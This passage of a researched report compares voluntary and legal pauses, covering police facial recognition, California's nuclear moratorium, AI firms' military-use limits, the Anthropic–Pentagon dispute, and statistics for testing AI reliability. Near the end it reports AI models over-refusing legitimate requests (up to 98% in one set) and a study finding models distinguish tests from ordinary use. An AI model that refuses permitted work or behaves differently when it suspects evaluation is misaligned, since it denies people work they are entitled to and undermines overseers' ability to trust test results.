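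The local checks were also weak. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned as the trial began that she had not approved it, and the police replied that they only had to submit an assessment. The city's police commission had not objected because the project was only a test. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the supplier as Corsight AI and reported that a fault had stopped the matching for a week. Police in Essex, England, had temporarily paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias. The Edmonton police had still not issued their report on the trial. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, called the programme probably the riskiest police algorithm she had seen in Canada (Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams*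 (2026)).

### The law that did not come

Members of Congress introduced many bills on facial recognition, but none became law. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023, would have stopped federal use and pressured local police to stop. Another bill would have required a warrant for most police searches using the technology. By December 2026, the United States still had no general federal statute on how police may use facial recognition.

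States and cities did more. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in May 2019, more than a year before Amazon's pause. By May 2021, according to the ACLU, 15 cities had bans, including Boston and Jackson, Mississippi, as did the states of Virginia and Vermont. By the end of 2024, about 15 states had some limit on police use, such as a warrant requirement or a rule that a match alone cannot justify an arrest.

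Several of these measures did not last. California barred facial recognition on police body cameras for three years from January 2020, and legislators did not renew the ban when it expired. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but in 2022 allowed police to use it again to investigate violent crimes. *The Washington Post* later revealed that a private camera network had been sending the city's officers live facial recognition alerts, which the new rules did not permit.

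Virginia handled its change of policy better. Its 2021 law stopped local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorised it. In 2022 the legislature authorised it for listed purposes, and required software with a true positive rate of at least 98% in a relevant federal test and little variation between demographic groups. Legislators who disliked the outcome could see who had made the decision and what standard the software had to meet, whereas customers of Amazon and Microsoft can't see this for those companies' decisions.

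Police could still buy from other companies, such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus, which had sold face matching to American police for years. Detroit had spent an estimated $1.8 million on its system since 2017 and used it in 117 investigations in 2020, according to Biometric Update's report on Amazon's extension. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Its chief executive said in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employed law enforcement officers and found that 20 owned or used facial recognition.

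More recently, federal immigration officers have scanned people's faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which uses NEC's software. Police in San Francisco and Austin have also got around local bans by asking officers in neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

The pauses therefore did little to limit police use of facial recognition. A department that wanted the technology in 2021 could buy it as easily as before. Amazon's pause did lead its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, to stop using Rekognition to search mugshots.

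### California's wait for a nuclear waste site

California had made a similar promise in 1976, when it barred new nuclear power plants until the state's Energy Commission found that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste existed and that the federal government had approved it. Plants already operating or under construction could continue. The law came days before a referendum on a stricter measure, which voters rejected by about two to one.

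In 1978 the commission found that no such technology existed, and it has never found otherwise. The same year the legislature refused to exempt Sundesert, a plant planned near the Arizona border, and the utility abandoned it. Companies challenged the law because only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, accepting that the state's purpose was economic. States may decide which power stations are worth building, and a plant with nowhere to send its used fuel might have to close early or cost more than expected.

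The federal government then failed to do its part. A 1982 law committed it to start collecting used fuel by 1998, and in 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to investigate. Nevada fought the choice. The Energy Department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application and Congress stopped funding the project. Courts have since made the government pay utilities more than $10 billion in damages for the delay. The country still has no permanent site for this waste, most of which remains at the plants that produced it.

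California's law was still in force at the start of 2026, and its condition was no closer to being met than in 1983. Lawmakers have proposed exceptions, including a 2025 bill for small modular reactors. In 2022 the legislature voted to keep Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, open until 2030, which the 1976 law allowed because the plant already existed. Other states with similar laws have dropped the condition. Wisconsin repealed its version in 2016, Kentucky changed its version in 2017 to require only a storage plan, and Illinois lifted its moratorium in steps, the last of them signed in January 2026. Legislators in each state ended the pause because they wanted reactors again, although the waste problem had not changed.

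Both cases made one party's pause depend on another party's action, which removes the usual incentive to do the promised work. A company waiting on the FDA can run the tests itself, but a Californian utility could not build a national waste site and Microsoft could not pass a statute. The other party also has little reason to hurry. Senators lost nothing when Amazon stopped selling software that police could buy elsewhere, and a federal government that had ignored a legal duty and a $10 billion bill was not going to act for the sake of California's power planners.

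California's pause was nonetheless better designed. The state could decide whether plants made economic sense but had no authority over the waste, so it made sense to make a federal act the condition. The law also specifies what must exist and which body must find that it does, and anyone who disagrees can go to court. Amazon hoped for "appropriate rules" but didn't define them, and it alone would decide whether a law was good enough. It could also resume sales at any time without one.

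### Did the pauses buy time?

Supporters of voluntary pauses can accept most of this and still argue that the companies did some good. The announcements drew attention to the error rates and the wrongful arrests, and they made it harder for police chiefs to present the technology as uncontroversial. In them, three very large companies publicly committed to wanting regulation, or at least to not selling without it. Many of the state laws on facial recognition were passed after 2020.

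The timing only modestly supports this argument. San Francisco and several other cities had acted before the companies did, and the protests of 2020 probably drove both the pauses and the laws that followed. Amazon's pause came after two years of campaigning by the ACLU, shareholders and others, so it looks more like a result of changing attitudes than a cause. Vermont and Virginia might well have acted anyway. But legislators in a dozen states did use those years, and a state considering a ban in 2021 did not face arguments from Amazon that its police customers would suffer.

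A lawsuit changed one supplier's conduct more firmly than any pledge did. The ACLU sued Clearview under an Illinois law that requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting their face data. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling database access to most private companies nationwide, and to Illinois police for five years. It could still sell to police elsewhere, but it would have to answer to a judge if it reinterpreted the settlement.

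Axon's pause is the best evidence that a voluntary pause can gain time. It held for more than six years, including nearly three after California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras had lapsed. It mattered because Axon dominates the body camera market, so a police force could not easily find another supplier of live face matching for its officers' cameras, though it could for mugshot searches. Accuracy improved in the meantime, as the board had hoped. But by the end, Axon no longer had the board, and there was no published account of how the technology measured up to the board's standard.

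## How have AI developers' limits on military and surveillance use fared?

Axon's ethics board at least wrote down what would make it reconsider. Most companies that build general-purpose AI models have not. The same model can summarise a supply report, sift intercepted messages or help choose a target, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each barred some of these uses. Google and OpenAI later removed or rewrote their bans. Anthropic kept two limits when the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that it drop them. In early 2026 the department excluded Anthropic's models from its systems.

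### Google's list of 2018

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest the following spring, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. They included four kinds of application that the company would not pursue:

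- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Google's list of banned AI uses set no conditions for lifting the bans. Pichai did not promise to reconsider weapons once AI became more accurate or governments had agreed on rules for it. The ban was based on a view of what Google should build, so no research finding could end it, and the company could cancel it whenever it liked.

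Google cancelled its ban on certain military and surveillance uses of AI on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced new principles in a blog post. They wrote that billions of people now used AI, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Under the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any application by name.

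These are serious reasons for a company to work with a democratic government's armed forces, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made them stronger than they were in 2018. But they concern rivalry between countries, whereas the employees had objected to building tools that help to kill people. Hassabis and Manyika did not argue that such tools had become safer or easier to control, and they did not have to, because Google had never stated what would justify changing the policy. By contrast, the British ministers who lifted the fracking moratorium had to justify setting aside a condition that their own government had set.

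### OpenAI's military clause

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses because they carried a high risk of physical harm. That month the company rewrote the policy and removed the phrase, but it still prohibited customers from using its models to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

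Narrowing the old clause was defensible because, read literally, it barred an army hospital from using ChatGPT to plan its shifts. But OpenAI replaced a ban on a whole field of activity, which outsiders could understand, with a ban on harm, which depends on how the company interprets each request. As with Google, no condition had to be met before OpenAI removed the clause.

Eighteen months later, in July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out much of the text, but the documents show that the companies would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military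 decision making", and that all four agreements provided for a two-way exchange of data.

By mid-2025, none of the four companies was refusing military work. Anthropic had gone further than the others, and its Claude models were at first the only ones available on the military's classified networks, according to a New York Times story carried by the Miami Herald.

### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 Anthropic supplied Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited "mass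 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so nobody outside the government can say whether users followed them. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger, and it gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

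In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term.

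Amodei publicly refused a day before the deadline. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gives a different reason for each limit, and the limits would end in different ways, if at all.

His refusal on fully autonomous weapons was conditional. He defined them as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and attack targets automatically. He did not object to the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, and he thought even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the proper guardrails they would need "don't exist today". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

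The limit Amodei described came closest to a conditional pause. He named an activity, gave a reason for limiting it that could stop being true, and proposed work that might remove that reason. But he did not say how reliable a system would have to be, whether in errors per thousand decisions or compared with a human crew. He did not name anyone to test it or set a date for reconsidering the limit. He also did not say whether the missing guardrails were technical controls, military procedures or laws, so it was unclear who was supposed to create them.

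Anthropic has also not published the scope, cost or timetable of its research offer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon passed over a detailed plan or a brief suggestion.

Some of this is excusable in a short public reply to an ultimatum, and Amodei had given more detail in private. In an email of 15 January he explained Anthropic's proposed guardrails in terms of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Still, the court's account of the emails mentions no threshold, and an official who wanted to satisfy Anthropic would not have known what the company required.

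Amodei gave two other reasons for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance. He called it "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that research could not resolve. He also argued that it is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may be harmless individually into a picture of a person's whole life, and do this for everyone at once.

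Anthropic's surveillance limit amounts to a ban, at least until the company changes its mind, because Amodei's legal objection does not work as a condition for lifting it. If Congress restricted mass domestic surveillance, the limit would become unnecessary. If Congress expressly allowed it, that would settle his legal objection but not his objection from democratic values. The limit protects only people in the United States, and Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He did not say how many people make surveillance "mass".

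In the private emails, Amodei had also given a technical reason, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Better engineering could fix that problem, but he left it out of the public statement, where he treated surveillance as a matter of principle.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but it objected to a supplier setting limits that the law did not. Amodei's correspondence with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, became public at the end of June. Constantin (2026) concludes from it in *Anthropic* that the real dispute was over whether an AI company can bar the military from particular uses at all.

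According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting. He also said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

The idea of a veto had some basis. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic probably meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would see it as having to phone a software company for permission. The lack of a threshold that anyone could apply made this worse, because only Anthropic could say when an exception was justified.

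Michael also cited a time when an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object, but an official could reasonably worry that it might object the next time.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer reasons that elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how a war is fought.

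Some opponents of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private companies to have power over decisions in warfare that belong to states, including the choice of guardrails.

This argument is strong against a supplier that might interfere in an operation, but weaker against one that declines a use in advance and in writing, since the Pentagon can plan around a known gap or buy another model to fill it. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The department had also worked under both limits without calling them a security risk.

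The Pentagon promised that it had no plans for either use, but a department with no plans loses little by agreeing to a limit, so its insistence on keeping the option gives outsiders a reason to doubt the promise. If the promise was sincere, though, Anthropic's limits were not preventing anything in February 2026, and the company was risking a great deal for protection against some later decision. The Pentagon also has its own rules for testing autonomous systems, so the law was not the only safeguard on weapons. "Any lawful use" offered much less protection on surveillance, for the reason Amodei gave about bought data.

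### The blacklisting

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline expired, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it had six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security". He also barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with the company, even those unrelated to defence.

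In 2010, Congress created the power that Hegseth used, to protect military systems from tampering. It defined a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert such a system. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company. Three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force a company to supply something essential. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

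After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter on 4 March. In the memorandum Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter its model during a war. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and the next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

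### The companies that took its place

Anthropic's rivals quickly reached agreements with the Pentagon. xAI had agreed to "all lawful uses" on classified systems on 23 February. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the blacklisting. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements under which eight companies would supply AI "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop (2026) lists them as SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

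This was only two months after Anthropic's refusal. A week before the refusal, a senior official told reporters that the administration expected OpenAI and Google to accept the term, although people familiar with the talks were less sure, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). As with facial recognition, the buyer had other suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the companies on the new list, still have their own pauses on selling facial recognition to American police.

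OpenAI said it had kept the same limits as Anthropic and still won the contract. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement honoured two of the company's principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". OpenAI also said it had built in safeguards to make its models behave properly.

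A commander can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets, so "human responsibility" does not rule out the weapons that Anthropic refused to power. The contract language that OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes, except to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That exception restates rules that already bind the military, and if the Pentagon relaxes its policy, OpenAI's limit relaxes too. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it had added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. This clause goes further because it also covers data the government buys. But The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the agreement still allows any use the government considers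 legal.

The same article reports that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in a version of the contract that officials released to The Intercept. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version's contents. OpenAI said that the phrase came from an early draft, that the company had rejected it, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then retracted the confirmation. The Pentagon later said that no active contract with OpenAI includes the phrase.

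The denials may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check them because the government blacked out the corresponding passage in the later agreement. The Intercept is also not a disinterested party, since it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. Either way, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Before it fell out with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked at least one other company for models that would rarely refuse a request.

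All of this shows one supplier replacing another, but whether the two uses also moved is unknown. No public evidence shows that any company's general-purpose model is now running a fully autonomous weapon or a programme of mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon has denied planning either. The nearest sign is a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, and Axios reported in February that xAI was bidding in it. OpenAI took part only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets.

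### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws, the 2010 statute on military systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to an exclusion under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to MeriTalk, its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a war. That designation therefore still barred contractors from using Claude on defence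 work.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government had changed its argument by then. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could use hidden access to disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the military had installed it. The model does not change by itself, and Pentagon staff and cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

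The remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk rose as the company became hostile "through the press". She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that they had punished the company without giving it a chance to respond. Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating after the designation and were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

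By contrast, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with an unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Katsas raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

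The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the 2018 law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic had put its restrictions in the contract, whereas a saboteur hides what the product will do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the dissent by arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, while the words Congress used point to different threats.

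The majority's worry about refusals is reasonable. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a refusal in combat could lead to deaths before anyone fixed it. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also spoke of "a very real prospect of new red lines" in later versions, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

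But the worry applies to every supplier of these models, and a buyer can deal with it by testing each version, writing its needs into the contract or choosing another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the same hearing that a government that distrusts a model can decline to buy it. Swingle answered that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. The department could have stopped using Claude the same day, so it is hard to see why speed required a security designation. However, the designation also kept Claude out of contractors' work on the department's systems, which the Pentagon can fairly say it needed to control.

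Both rulings can stand because they concern different measures. The government made this point in a letter to the appeals court after losing in California (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)).

| Measure | What it does | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| President's order of 27 February | Stops all federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked it |
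| Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | Stops military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Excludes Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them | D.C. Circuit upheld it |

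On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also complained that Hegseth had skipped the legally required notice by "invoking 'an urgent national security interest' in a single conclusory sentence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

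### Which limits held, and what they cost

Google kept its list of prohibited AI uses for less than seven years, and OpenAI dropped its ban on military use before signing its first large Pentagon contract. Google lost some business by keeping the list. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a general Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. By the time Google dropped the list, military work had become more attractive and rivals were taking on such work.

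Anthropic's two limits are the only ones that a company has kept under heavy pressure from a customer. Anthropic never signed a contract without them, but in practice they no longer restrain the Pentagon, which has stopped buying from the one supplier that insisted on them. The government's other dealings with the company continued. In April, officials discussed cooperation on Mythos at the White House, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Neither side has said whether the two limits apply to that work.

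The cost to Anthropic is hard to measure because the main figures come from the company itself. It told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Lin's injunction limited the damage. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic estimated its losses from the designation at billions of dollars.

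The lesson for the next company depends on which court was right about the motive. If Lin is right, officials punished Anthropic for arguing in public, and a supplier that quietly declined the same uses might have lost only the contract. If the D.C. Circuit's majority is right, the refusal itself justified the exclusion, and any supplier that keeps a limit the Pentagon dislikes risks the same treatment, even if it does so quietly. The government told the San Francisco court that even a contract on the government's terms would not have removed the risk, because Anthropic could still secretly alter a future model. By that reasoning, Anthropic might have been excluded even if it had dropped both limits on 27 February.

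Trade associations told the court that the suppliers they represent feared similar treatment without any prior findings, and 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. The dispute did strengthen the limits in one respect, by making them widely known. OpenAI felt it had to say that its own agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, and then to tighten the wording.

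The developers' record is weakest on promised research. Google and OpenAI promised none. Anthropic offered to research the reliability of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not take up the offer, and neither has reported any joint research since. Anthropic could do some of this work alone, for example by publishing how often its models misidentify targets in simulations. But it cannot test a model in a real weapon without the military, which has the weapons, test ranges and combat data. The Pentagon now has eight other suppliers on its classified networks, and none has made its cooperation depend on the results of such research.

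## What evidence would show that an AI system is reliable enough to lift a restriction?

Anthropic never said how reliable an AI system would have to be before it could power fully autonomous weapons. Nobody can check whether a system is "reliable enough" until someone defines what counts as a failure, where the system will work, how often it may fail there, and what it must match or beat, such as a human operator or an existing weapon.

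### Defining the failure and the rate

A weapon can fail by attacking the wrong thing, by letting a real threat through, or by not responding at all. Each kind of error needs its own limit, because designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of another. For example, a weapon that never fires won't hit civilians, but it won't stop threats either. Refusals by AI models need a limit too. EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for armed forces, reported in 2026 that some public models refused up to 98% of a set of legitimate military questions. The company profits from that finding, but the D.C. Circuit's majority also feared refusals from Claude.

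Testers must also decide how much of the system to test. On the first day of the American attack on Iran in 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The military was using Claude that day, and some people suspected that it had played a part. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports another explanation, by the technology scholar Kevin Baker. He argued that the targeting software, Maven Smart System, had relied on old records of the site, which had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. People had failed to update a database, he wrote, and others had built "a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". If he is right, the school would have been hit even if Claude had passed every test of its own reliability, so testing has to cover everything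 from the database to the launch.

The acceptable error rate depends on how many chances the system has to fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 batteries. The batteries had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. If commanders expect a weapon to make 10,000 attack decisions and will tolerate one mistaken attack, the highest acceptable error rate is 1 in 10,000.

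Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that tired and frightened soldiers also make mistakes, and that a machine that made fewer would save lives even if it were far from perfect. That is a good reason to compare the machine with people rather than perfection. But few published figures exist on how often crews misidentify targets, so testers would usually have to put human crews through the same trials.

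### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% confidence limit on the failure rate, testers find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

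Every failure during the test adds to the number of trials needed:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

A reliable system can still fail a strict test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, even though it is ten times better than the test requires. Testers should therefore set the number of trials and the number of permitted failures before they begin. Otherwise a supplier could repeat the test until its system passed, or a buyer could reject a reliable system because of one unlucky result.

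In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were safer than human drivers. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12 and a half years to cover the distance.

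Kalra and Paddock could use a well-measured record of human performance. Testers who must also measure human performance themselves need more trials. If human crews misidentify 2 targets in 1,000 and a machine misidentifies 1, an ordinary statistical comparison would need about 23,500 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A system that passes 30 scenarios 100 times each has 3,000 clean trials, but if it always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they count as only 30, and its failure rate could be as high as about 10%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario makes the 3,000 trials equivalent to about 275 independent ones. Testers therefore need many different scenarios, which take far more effort to produce than repeat runs.

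The formula also assumes that the trials resemble what the system will meet in use, but an enemy will look for the conditions that make it fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect Marines walking towards it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A flaw that appears in one of 10,000 ordinary approaches can appear every time after an enemy finds it. Testers can hire skilled people to attack the system and report how long they took to beat it, which is valuable evidence but does not give a failure rate.

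Even without an enemy, field conditions differ from the test. Simulation makes it practical to run 300,000 trials, but it measures how often the system fails in the simulator, so engineers must check a sample of the results against live trials. They can also run the system alongside human crews in real operations, recording what it would have done without letting it act. Edmonton's police did something similar when they withheld face-matching alerts from officers. This method produces field evidence while the restriction stays in place, though an enemy has no reason to adapt to a system that never fires.

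A later change to the model also undermines the result. Updating a conventional weapon's software may affect one function, which engineers can retest. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on tasks nobody meant to alter, so earlier trials count only as far as testers can show that the new version behaves the same way. If the supplier replaces the model several times a year, a test of 300,000 trials may be out of date before it is finished.

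Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could already distinguish evaluations from ordinary use far better than chance. If a model does behave differently, even a long run of trials without failures would not show that it is reliable in ordinary use.

### Rare targets and false alerts

When a system looks for something rare, most of its alerts can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Suppose police use software to scan 50,000 people at an event, and 10 of them are on a watch list. The software detects 90% of those on the list and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It gives 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 85% of its alerts are false. If 100 people were on the list, the same software would give 90 correct alerts and still about 50 false ones.

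Real facial recognition systems can have false alert rates well below 1 in 1,000. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police. At the recommended setting, it detected 89% of the people on the watch list. It wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 6,000 when the list had 10,000 faces and 1 in 60,000 when it had 1,000. The force later reported that it had scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, with about 2,000 correct alerts and ten false ones.

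| False-match rate | Where the rate comes from | Expected false alerts in a crowd of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Worked example | 50 |
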